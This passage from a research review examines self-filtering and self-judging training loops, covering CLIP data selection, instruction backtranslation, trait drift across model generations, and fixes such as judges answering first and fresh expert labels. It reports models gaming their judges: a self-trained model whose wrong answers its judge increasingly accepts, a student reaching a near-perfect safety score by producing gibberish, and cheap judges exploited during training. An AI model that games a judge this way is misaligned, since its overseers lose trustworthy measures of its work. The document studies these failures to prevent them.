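Duplicating the top 30% of pairs raises their share of the new mixture to 0.6/1.3, or 46%. The other pairs become less common but never disappear. Every round starts from the original pool, so a pair chosen eight times in a row still has only double weight. The preference therefore can't accumulate as it does when each round multiplies the previous weights.

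The researchers ran eight rounds and gave every comparison model the same amount of training. The table also includes scores on ImageNet, a test of recognizing the main object in a photograph.

| Training data | ImageNet | Average on 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 9.0 ± 0.1 | 19.0 ± 1.1 |
| Only the top 30% according to OpenAI's CLIP | 7.3 ± 0.2 | 17.3 ± 0.9 |
| Whole pool plus OpenAI's top 30% | 9.8 ± 0.0 | 19.6 ± 1.1 |
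| Self-filtering, top 40% duplicated | 9.4 ± 0.1 | 19.5 ± 1.0 |
| Self-filtering, top 30% duplicated | 9.6 ± 0.1 | 19.2 ± 1.1 |
| New model on the final 30% mixture | 9.9 ± 0.1 | 19.7 ± 0.9 |

Self-filtering raised the average by 0.2 or 0.5 points, which is less than the variation between runs. The ImageNet gains are clearer, because scores on that test varied much less.

These comparisons leave out the computation used for scoring. By the usual rule that running a model on a sample takes a third as much computation as training on it, scoring the pool adds about 30% to the computation for each round. For the model trained on the whole pool, doubling the training from 51.2 million to 102.4 million samples raised the average from 18.4 to 19.0. At that rate, using the scoring computation for more training instead would have gained roughly 0.2 points, as much as the 30% version gained.

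The second row shows that the value of strict filtering depends on the length of training. Using only OpenAI's top 30% raised the average from 13.5 to 15.8 in the short runs but lowered it from 19.0 to 17.3 in runs eight times as long. By the end of a long run, a model trained on the top 30% had seen each pair about 30 times, compared with about nine times for a model trained on the whole pool. Repetition may explain part of the decline, but Nicolicioiu and colleagues emphasize the loss of variety.

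The researchers keep the rejected pairs mainly because an early model can't distinguish a difficult pair from a mismatched one. For example, a microscope image of a parasite might have the parasite's Latin name as its caption. A model that hasn't learned the name will give this pair a low score, just as it would if the caption were an advertisement for shoes. If the researchers discard both pairs, the model may never learn the name. If they keep both in the training mixture, the model can learn the name from this pair and others like it, then select the pair in a later round. The researchers support this explanation with overall scores, but they did not track individual pairs to see how often this happened.

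Other experiments suggest that the selection itself is useful. A new model trained from the start on the final mixture did at least as well as the model that had produced it, so the gain does not depend on seeing the data in a particular order. The finished model also filtered 12.8 million pairs that it had never seen. This matters because a model can memorize the mismatched pairs in its own training data, which would make its scores for them less reliable. A model trained on the new pairs, with the chosen ones duplicated, averaged 19.2, compared with 18.3 without filtering and 18.6 when OpenAI's CLIP chose the pairs.

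Nicolicioiu and colleagues nevertheless warn that a model tends to select examples that confirm what it has already learned. They expect mixing in the whole pool to reduce this problem but not solve it completely.

### When a better model is a better filter

The loop depends on better models making better filters, and earlier work had cast doubt on this. Fang and colleagues filtered the same 128 million pairs with a range of CLIP models, then trained a new model on each selection. A filter's ImageNet score did not predict the score of the model trained on its selection. One filter scored 30% lower than OpenAI's CLIP on ImageNet but selected equally useful data. Fang and colleagues had considered applying filters recursively to get ever better models, but concluded from this result that the idea did not seem to work.

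"Data Filtering Networks" found that a filter's usefulness depended more on how clean its training data was than on its own ImageNet score. The experiment started with 10 million image-text pairs from a high-quality collection and replaced a growing share with unfiltered web data. The filters' ImageNet scores fell gradually, but with even a small share of unfiltered pairs in the training data, the filters' selections were only slightly better than no filtering.

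*Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning* (Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence for both views. In its method, a trained reference model guides the training of a second model. Training gives priority to examples that the reference model handles well but the second model does not yet. Stricter filtering of the reference model's training data made the reference model weaker but a better guide. The strictest filtering improved the second model by 2.7%, and the mildest by 0.3%.

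They then trained five reference models on the same strictly filtered dataset for different lengths of time. Here, models that performed better were also better guides for selecting data. The relationship began to break down after about a billion samples, or ten passes through the dataset. Adding more carefully selected data allowed further improvement.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues use this distinction to reconcile their results with those of Fang and colleagues. They claim only that a model becomes a better filter as it becomes more capable over a single training run. Models trained separately on different data may not follow this pattern.

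This explanation fits the continuously trained model better than the four models trained from scratch, which learned from different selections. The contamination experiment suggests another reason for their progress. The first filter learned only from unfiltered data, and its selection gained 1.1 points, less than half of the 2.3 points gained with OpenAI's filter. Later filters learned from cleaner pairs and came closer to OpenAI's. Because the models became more capable as their training data became cleaner, the experiment can't show which change made them better filters.

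Before replacing the scorer with a new model that does better on benchmarks, a developer should compare models trained on the data each scorer selects.

Starting with data that people have checked may also achieve more than repeated filtering. Fang and colleagues trained a small filter on 357 million images with human-verified captions, refined it on standard image datasets, and used it once to select about 15% of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. A model trained on the selection scored 81.4% on ImageNet, compared with 79.2% for the previous best public selection from that pool. Adding the verified pairs to the final model's training data barely improved it further. If the same is true of text, developers with a limited supply of expert-labeled documents would do better to use them to train the filter than to add them to the model's training data.

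### Selection by language models

*Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), reports that developers still mostly use rules and separate scorers to filter large open text collections because these methods take little compute. More methods now estimate how much a document would help the particular model being trained, but the survey notes that these estimates go out of date as the model learns. Yang and colleagues consider repeated scoring more practical in post-training, where datasets are smaller and developers have more ways to judge the results automatically.

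Instruction backtranslation, an early example from post-training, turns ordinary web text into examples of questions and answers. Li, Yu and colleagues developed it at Meta and described it in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023). They began with 3,200 examples written by people and about 502,000 passages from the web, and trained a model to write an instruction that each passage could answer. For a passage about the history of diamond cuts, for example, the model wrote a request for the most popular cuts of the Art Deco era.

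Many of these pairs were poor, and training on all of them did not improve the model. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a model on the human examples alone and had it rate every pair on a five-point scale. They fine-tuned a second model on the human examples and the highest-rated pairs, then had it rate all the pairs again. They trained the final model on the pairs selected by this second model.

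They also checked both raters against one of the researchers, who had labeled 250 pairs and called 20% of them good. Precision is the share of a rater's chosen pairs that the researcher called good, and recall is the share of the good pairs that the rater chose. The last column shows how often a 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on 100 of the chosen pairs, beat an older OpenAI model.

| Rater | Precision | Recall | Win rate |
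|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.44 | 0.09 | 35.7% ± 3.0 |
| Second model | 0.52 | 0.44 | 37.7% ± 3.1 |
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 41.0% ± 3.1 |

The second model found about 22 of the 50 good pairs, while the first found four or five. The second model found more mainly because it accepted about four times as many pairs. Leniency alone would usually lower precision, but precision rose slightly, which suggests that the model's judgment also improved. However, the first model accepted only about ten pairs, too few to measure its precision well. The win rate rose by two points, which is within the margin of error.

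This is evidence that a second round can bring a model's standard closer to a person's. But both models learned from the same 3,200 human examples, which limited how far their standards could drift, and there was no third round. GPT-4 also agreed with the researcher far more closely than either model did, so a stronger outside rater would have been more accurate than another round of self-selection.

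Tan and colleagues use a finished model to rewrite and judge text during pretraining. They describe this model as normally coming from an earlier cycle of self-improvement, but in their experiments the judges were fixed outside models, and no student model became the judge for the next student.

One of these experiments shows that a single criterion can be misleading. When the student trained on its own continuations without a judge, its output became meaningless strings of words and symbols. Its safety score rose from 76.9 to 99.5 because the strings contained nothing harmful, but it won only 2% of quality comparisons against the original model. When a judge selected for both safety and quality from 16 attempts and the original text, the safety score reached 91.1 and the student won 73.6% of the comparisons.

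For factuality, the same OpenAI model was the judge in training and in much of the final evaluation, so some of the improvement could reflect that judge's preferences. The student also improved from 22.4 to 27.7 on a multiple-choice truthfulness test that needed no judge, so at least part of the gain was independent of those preferences.

Tan and colleagues also found a proxy gap in a smaller judge, which at first chose continuations that felt complete over ones that fitted the preceding text. To correct this, they had a larger model spoil good passages, then trained the judge to identify the originals. Developers could similarly train a scorer for expertise by inserting known errors into sound specialist articles. The scorer would learn to detect those kinds of error, though perhaps not the subtler mistakes that experts make.

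### From captions to expertise

CLIP is unusually well suited to filtering its own data because its training and the filter use the same measure, the similarity between an image and its caption. Training raises this similarity for matching pairs, and the filter selects the pairs where it is highest, so progress in training should directly improve the filter. A language model, by contrast, learns to predict text, which is a different task from judging expertise. It could get better at predicting medical articles, including their typical mistakes, without getting better at recognizing which ones are sound.

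Fang and colleagues say they do not know what would replace image–caption similarity in a filter for text. A web page has no separate caption to compare it with. They also trained filters to tell a trusted collection from ordinary web data, a common design for text, but these worked much worse for images than CLIP did.

Even the match between a caption and an image is an imperfect criterion. A CLIP model can match a picture of a sign to its caption by reading the words on the sign, without learning much about what objects look like. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of CLIP filtering, found that the filter treats data about overrepresented social groups as higher quality. Average scores on the 38 tasks could still rise even if either bias grew from round to round.

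Nicolicioiu and colleagues measured how useful each selection was for training, but did not have people check whether later models judged matches more accurately. Such a check would be fairly easy, because most people can tell whether a caption describes a photograph.

Developers filtering for expertise could follow Li and colleagues and compare every new scorer with the same human labels. They would need more than 250 labels from specialists. With only 50 good examples, a measured recall of 44% could reflect a true recall of anywhere from about 30% to 58%. If a scorer's recall fell by three points each round, it could drop 15 points over five rounds before such a small test reliably showed the decline.

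## Experiments that track drift across generations

Several recent experiments trained language models on their own output over repeated rounds, but none used expertise as the criterion. They tracked either traits, such as a taste for gambling, or the correctness of answers, so they show how such loops behave but not what would happen to a standard of expertise. Traits changed a lot when a judge chose the training answers, and mostly persisted or faded when the researchers kept every answer. Some judges became much less reliable over the rounds, while one improved slightly.

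### When a judge selects

In 2026, an independent researcher ran short selection loops on two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, after fine-tuning them to have an unusual trait. Some tended to choose risky gambles, and others to write insecure code. Each round had four steps:

1. The model wrote six answers to each prompt.
2. A judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it preferred.
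3. The researcher fine-tuned the model on the kept answers.
4. The researcher measured the trait again on separate prompts.

For gambling, the measure was the share of answers that chose the risky option. For insecure code, it was a score from 0 to 1 for how insecure the model's coding habits were by its own description, which may not match the code it would write.

The researcher analyzed the results with the breeder's equation, which predicts how a herd or crop changes when breeders choose the parents:

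*R* = *h*² × *S*

*S* is the difference between the chosen parents and the average of their generation, *h*² is the share of that difference that the offspring inherit, and *R* is the resulting change from one generation to the next. If a farmer breeds from cows that give 4 litres more milk a day than the herd average, and *h*² is 0.3, the next generation will give about 1.2 litres more.

A model can copy its training answers much more faithfully than a calf inherits its mother's milk yield. The researcher therefore set heritability (*h*²) to 1, predicting that the trait's average after training would equal its average among the kept answers. Over 340 rounds, this prediction was off by an average of 0.081 on the 0-to-1 scale, while predicting no change was off by 0.128.

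*S* depends on two quantities that the researcher measured in every round. The spread is the standard deviation of the trait among the six candidates. The agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the trait. Then

*S* ≈ spread × agreement

The usual formula also includes a factor for how strict the selection is. If scores follow a bell curve, the top two of six average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, so the factor here is close to 1. The product accounted for about 80% of the variation in *S* over 367 rounds.

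For example, if a model chooses the gamble in half of its answers to each prompt, the spread is 0.5, and a judge with an agreement of 0.2 raises the share of gambles by about 10 percentage points. When the share is 90%, the spread is 0.3, and the same judge adds 6 points. Once every answer is a gamble, selection can't change the share. This fits the experiment, in which most of the change came in the first rounds.

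Measurements from the first round alone predicted a run's final value with an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. Developers of a loop that selects for expertise could try the same forecast by having specialists rate a sample of candidates for correctness and for polish, measuring how closely the scorer's ratings follow each, and estimating which quality the loop will strengthen.

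Most of the remaining error arose because the agreement between the judge's preferences and the trait changed during a run. This agreement depends on the answers the judge has to choose from, and every round of training changes those answers. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, this made the trait rise in some runs and fall in others. A developer who ran such a loop only once could therefore mistake a chance result for the loop's general tendency.

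### When nobody selects

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when models train on their own output without a judge. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect. The researchers gave each model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism and pessimism about Nvidia shares. In the main experiments, each model wrote a set of texts, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on all of them.

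GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of each trait out of 100, based on the answers to twelve questions. The researchers counted a run as amplification if the score rose at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth cycle or later.

The traits mostly persisted or faded. With enough examples in each cycle, "bliss", a mystical and effusive tone, lasted for 20 cycles without getting stronger. The researchers also had models write free-form documents, which is closer to pretraining than answering questions is. A trait grew stronger in only 12 of these 270 trials. In two examples with a 32-billion-parameter model, the trait grew with 30 documents per cycle but not with 50.

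The researchers then tried to reproduce cases in which training on chat answers had amplified a trait. With the same starting model and new random seeds for the later cycles, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs. When they also retrained the starting model, it grew in only one of 170. Amplification often ruined the text. One model scored nearly the maximum for superstitious optimism by producing little except lucky emojis.

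The exception was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely and a rejected answer less likely. In each cycle, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. When each cycle trained the latest model further, superstitious optimism and bliss grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and a tendency to give harmful advice barely grew. The answers often stayed coherent, although in some runs the sentences became very short.

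When the researchers restarted from the original model in each cycle, the growth mostly disappeared. It remained only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and it stopped after the second cycle. A model that kept training on its own documents without preferences showed no growth, so continued training alone did not cause it.

The breeder's equation may explain why the two studies reached such different results. If developers keep every answer, the kept answers have the same average as the candidates, so *S* is zero and the equation predicts no change, though copying errors can still weaken the trait. Preference training again pushes the trait in one direction, because it rewards whatever distinguishes the latest model from the original. If one cycle adds 5 points to a trait, ten cycles that build on one another could add 50, while ten cycles that each start from the original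 model could each add only about 5.

The Llama 2 experiment by Guo and colleagues supports this explanation, because selecting passages by quality affected the model's grammar while selecting them at random did not. But the gambling experiment and the idempotence study also differed in their traits, models and amounts of data. A cleaner comparison would train the same model on two answers picked by a judge in some runs and two picked at random in others.

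Models can still change in other ways without selection. *Break Step* (2026) describes eight models trained on their own text. Five drifted slowly. Their text became longer, and after three generations their perplexity was between a third higher and about twice as high as at the start. The other three became incoherent.

A trait can also persist after it becomes less visible. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the share of answers expressing an inherited trait fell from 56% in the first generation to 21% in the tenth. The trait's presence in the models' internal activity, as measured by a probe, fell at most about half as much. Similarly, in a filtering loop, a bias that had faded from a model's writing might still influence its ratings.

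The findings on imitation are reassuring about text that models absorb by accident, but a self-filtering loop is closer to the gambling experiment in that it selects text by design in every round.

### A judge that accepted more wrong answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested whether a model can improve by judging its own work. Qwen3-4B answered each school-level word problem in a set four times, then judged its answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou also checked the answers against the correct ones but did not use the results in training.

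| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted | 65% | 91% |

A developer who saw only the judge's verdicts would have concluded that the model had become very accurate. The gap between the acceptance rate and the true accuracy is

(1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of correct answers rejected

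The gap therefore cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without writing out its reasoning. When the model could write out its reasoning, it was right about 84% of the time and the gap was only 9 percentage points. The danger is greatest where a model is often wrong, which probably includes the hardest parts of any expert field.

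This failure can happen even when the judge's standard stays the same. When Zhou froze the original judge and showed it wrong answers from both models, it accepted 89% of the later model's and 65% of the earlier model's. The later model's wrong answers more often triggered mistakes that the judge would have made from the start. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap barely changed.

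The effect was less consistent in Google's Gemma 3, where it appeared in three of five runs. It also appeared without any training. When a judge chose among 16 programs for each coding problem, the gap between its approval rate and the share that passed the tests grew from 20 to 59 percentage points, and the chosen programs were hardly better than programs picked at random.

*Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) reports a similar decline in judges for robot-control and self-driving models. During one loop, the share of bad choices that the judge accepted on driving scenes from Boston rose from 16% to 38%. Before the loop began, following the judge gave slightly better results than letting the driving model choose for itself, but by the end it gave worse results. The researchers could measure this because they had a separate judge that the loop never used or changed.

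In one run from the same work, updating the judge on data that contained no failures left it unable to recognize the next model's failures. In other runs, updating the judge made little difference. Using a judge frozen before the loop began would have changed only 7 of 114 decisions and would not have changed the final model in any of the runs.

### A judge that improved

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained the judge as part of the loop and found that it got better. They trained three models in each round. The Challenger writes tasks that are hard for the Solver, the Solver learns to answer them, and the Judge scores the answers.

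Over ten rounds, the Judge's accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.95% on RM-Bench, an outside benchmark in which a model picks the better of two answers. Nearly all the gain came on hard pairs, where the better answer is plainer and the worse one more polished. Accuracy on these rose from 85.08% to 89.85%. On easy pairs, where the better answer is also more polished, it fell from 97.40% to 96.66%. The Judge apparently became less swayed by style, the opposite of what critics of self-filtering fear.

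Chu and colleagues did not train the Judge on its own scores. They used pairs of answers in which the way the answers were produced determined the label:

- The Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver trains to answer tasks.
- An answer assembled from the Solver's work on easier subtasks counts as better than an answer it wrote in one go.

To check these labels, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers. Its judgments matched the Solver–Challenger labels 88% of the time at first and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder for both models. Its judgments matched the subtask labels only 21% of the time in the first round, but 70% to 80% in later rounds. The researchers used equal numbers of both kinds of label, so by this measure only about 55% of the first round's labels were right.

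The Judge may have withstood such poor labels because it started out strong and each round changed it only a little. It began as an existing reward model, trained on preferences that people had helped to curate, so the loop included a good deal of human judgment even though the paper describes the method as self-evolution "from zero data".

Chu and colleagues also ran the loop with a frozen Judge. For three rounds, the Solver improved at nearly the same rate as with an unfrozen Judge, then leveled off. It finished 1.7 points lower on tests with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. Freezing the scorer is the simplest way to prevent drift, but this result suggests it can also limit the loop's improvement.

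The two loops had very different anchors. In Zhou's, only the judge's verdicts influenced training, and the exact answers were used only to measure the damage. In J-Zero, the labeling rules were fixed in advance, so the Judge could not change a label by scoring an answer differently. These rules are a weaker anchor than exact answers because the loop trains the models that write the answers, and so can change how often the rules are right, as it did when their accuracy fell from 88% to 66%.

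The tests also differ in that RM-Bench uses a fixed set of answers, while Zhou tested the judge on answers from a model that had learned to satisfy it. Zhou's frozen judge would have had the same RM-Bench score before and after the loop, even as it accepted more and more wrong answers. So the RM-Bench gain doesn't show that J-Zero's Judge would reject wrong answers from a Solver trained to win its approval. The Solver's average on seven mathematics tests is better evidence, because it rose from 44.3 to 51.2, which would be unlikely if the Solver had learned only to sound convincing.

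A model's judgment can also stay about the same after it trains on its own verdicts. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports on a model trained to write moral arguments, with itself as the judge. Both before and after training, it chose the argument people preferred in about 82% of the pairs on which it gave a clear verdict both times. This excludes pairs on which it could not decide or changed its answer when the order of the arguments was reversed.

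### Restarting and restoring variety

Restarting from the original model is the simplest remedy researchers have tried. It mostly stopped amplification in the preference training that Roe and colleagues studied, but it did not affect the slow drift that *Break Step* describes in one model, StableLM-2-1.6B. The basic self-filtering loop already restarts this way, but under nested filtering a restart does not restore the documents that earlier rounds removed.

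In one run of the gambling experiment, the answers had become so similar that the trait stopped changing. The researcher added answers from the original model, which gave the judge more variety to choose from, and its preferences began to move the trait again. The breeder's equation predicts this, since selection has a larger effect when the candidates vary more. It also predicts that variety will speed up a harmful change if the judge favors the wrong trait.

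Changing what the judge favored affected the direction of drift more clearly. One run had come close to always gambling, but it reversed when the researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always preferred the least risky answer. The researcher tried each of these changes only once.

In *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025), a model wrote several answers to each math problem and trained on the most common one as if it were correct. The accuracy of the most common answer improved early and then mostly leveled off, but it continued to rise when training also rewarded novel answers. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy. Majority voting requires answers that clearly match or differ, so the method would be hard to apply to essays.

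### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's hidden check against the correct answers revealed the problem but did not fix it. Zhou also tried several ways of making the judge itself more reliable, using wrong answers from the model after self-training:

| Method | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| The judge scores the answer it sees | 91% |
| The judge's instructions tell it to recompute the answer | 72% |
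| Judges from three model families must all accept | 65% |
| The judge writes its own answer before comparing | 1.2% |
| The judge solves the problem without seeing the answer | 1.0% |

The figures for recomputing and for answering first come from a sample of 128 problems, and the other figures come from the full test of 1,319. The judge could solve about 93% of these problems itself, but being given a plausible answer seems to have kept it from using that ability.

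When Zhou used the judge's independent solutions as the training reward, the judge accepted no wrong answers in three runs on the smaller sample, but the model's accuracy did not improve.

The method also requires a capable judge. In the coding experiment, when an 8-billion-parameter judge had to write its own solution first, the gap fell from 38 to 23 points, but with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge it grew from 59 to 64. Small distilled scorers might have the same problem.

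It also works best when there is a short answer to compare. A page about kidney disease has no single correct answer, but developers could ask the scorer for the usual dose of a drug before showing it a page that recommends a dose. Zhou leaves open-ended text to future work and suggests that judges could commit to a set of criteria in advance.

### Fresh expert labels

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tests how well new expert judgments can repair a judge that a model has learned to exploit. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments. An inexpensive judge, based on the same model as the writer, scored the work during training. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert.

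Training against the cheap judge helped at first, but within a few hundred steps the expert's scores began to fall. Ye and Benton therefore periodically collected new feedback from the expert, used it to update the cheap judge, and continued training. They measured success as a percentage of the improvement achieved by training directly on the expert's scores.

| Method | Short stories | Experiment plans |
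|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge without updates | 8% | 39% |
| New instructions for the judge, based on expert feedback | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Fine-tuning the judge on less expert feedback | about 80% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning the judge on more expert feedback | 100% | 100% |

Rewriting the judge's instructions helped with the stories, but for the experiment plans it did no better than leaving the judge unchanged. *PromptOps* reports that revising prompts can restore a judge's performance after the cases it sees have changed. That task may be easier, because the cases change for reasons such as new user behavior, not because a model is being trained to satisfy the judge.

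The experts' written feedback was more useful than their numerical scores for training a cheap judge. A judge trained only on the scores failed again within 200 steps of every update, while one trained on the feedback lasted much longer. Adding the scores to the feedback brought no further improvement. Developers who pay experts to check a judge should therefore ask them to explain their scores.

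Ye and Benton checked regularly for falling expert scores because they found the damage hard to reverse. Agreement between the cheap judge and the expert also tended to fall as training went on.

Reaching about 80% on the stories took roughly 7,500 judgments, up to 20 times fewer than direct training needed. Human experts spending ten minutes on each judgment would still need 1,250 hours. The results also come from two tasks with only one or two runs per method, and a model's judgments may be easier for another model to learn than a specialist's.

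Developers can use expert labels to check whether the judge has changed, as well as to update it. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labeled items and periodically rescoring them with the current judge. Because the items and labels stay the same, any lasting shift in the scores must come from the judge. This would detect a judge that had started to reward polish over correctness, but not the failure Zhou produced with a frozen judge, which appears only on newly written answers.

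When developers use labels to choose among several new scorers, those labels can overstate how good the winner is, because its lead is usually partly luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates the size of this effect with a version of the breeder's equation in which *h*² is the share of the variation in measured results that reflects real differences. Suppose six candidates have measured gains with a standard deviation of 2 points, and half of the variation is noise. The winner will appear to be about 2.5 points better than the average candidate, but its true advantage will be only about 1.3. Developers who choose a winner this way every round and add up the measured gains could record steady progress in a loop that is improving much more slowly, or not at all. Testing each winner on labels that weren't used to choose it would give an unbiased estimate.
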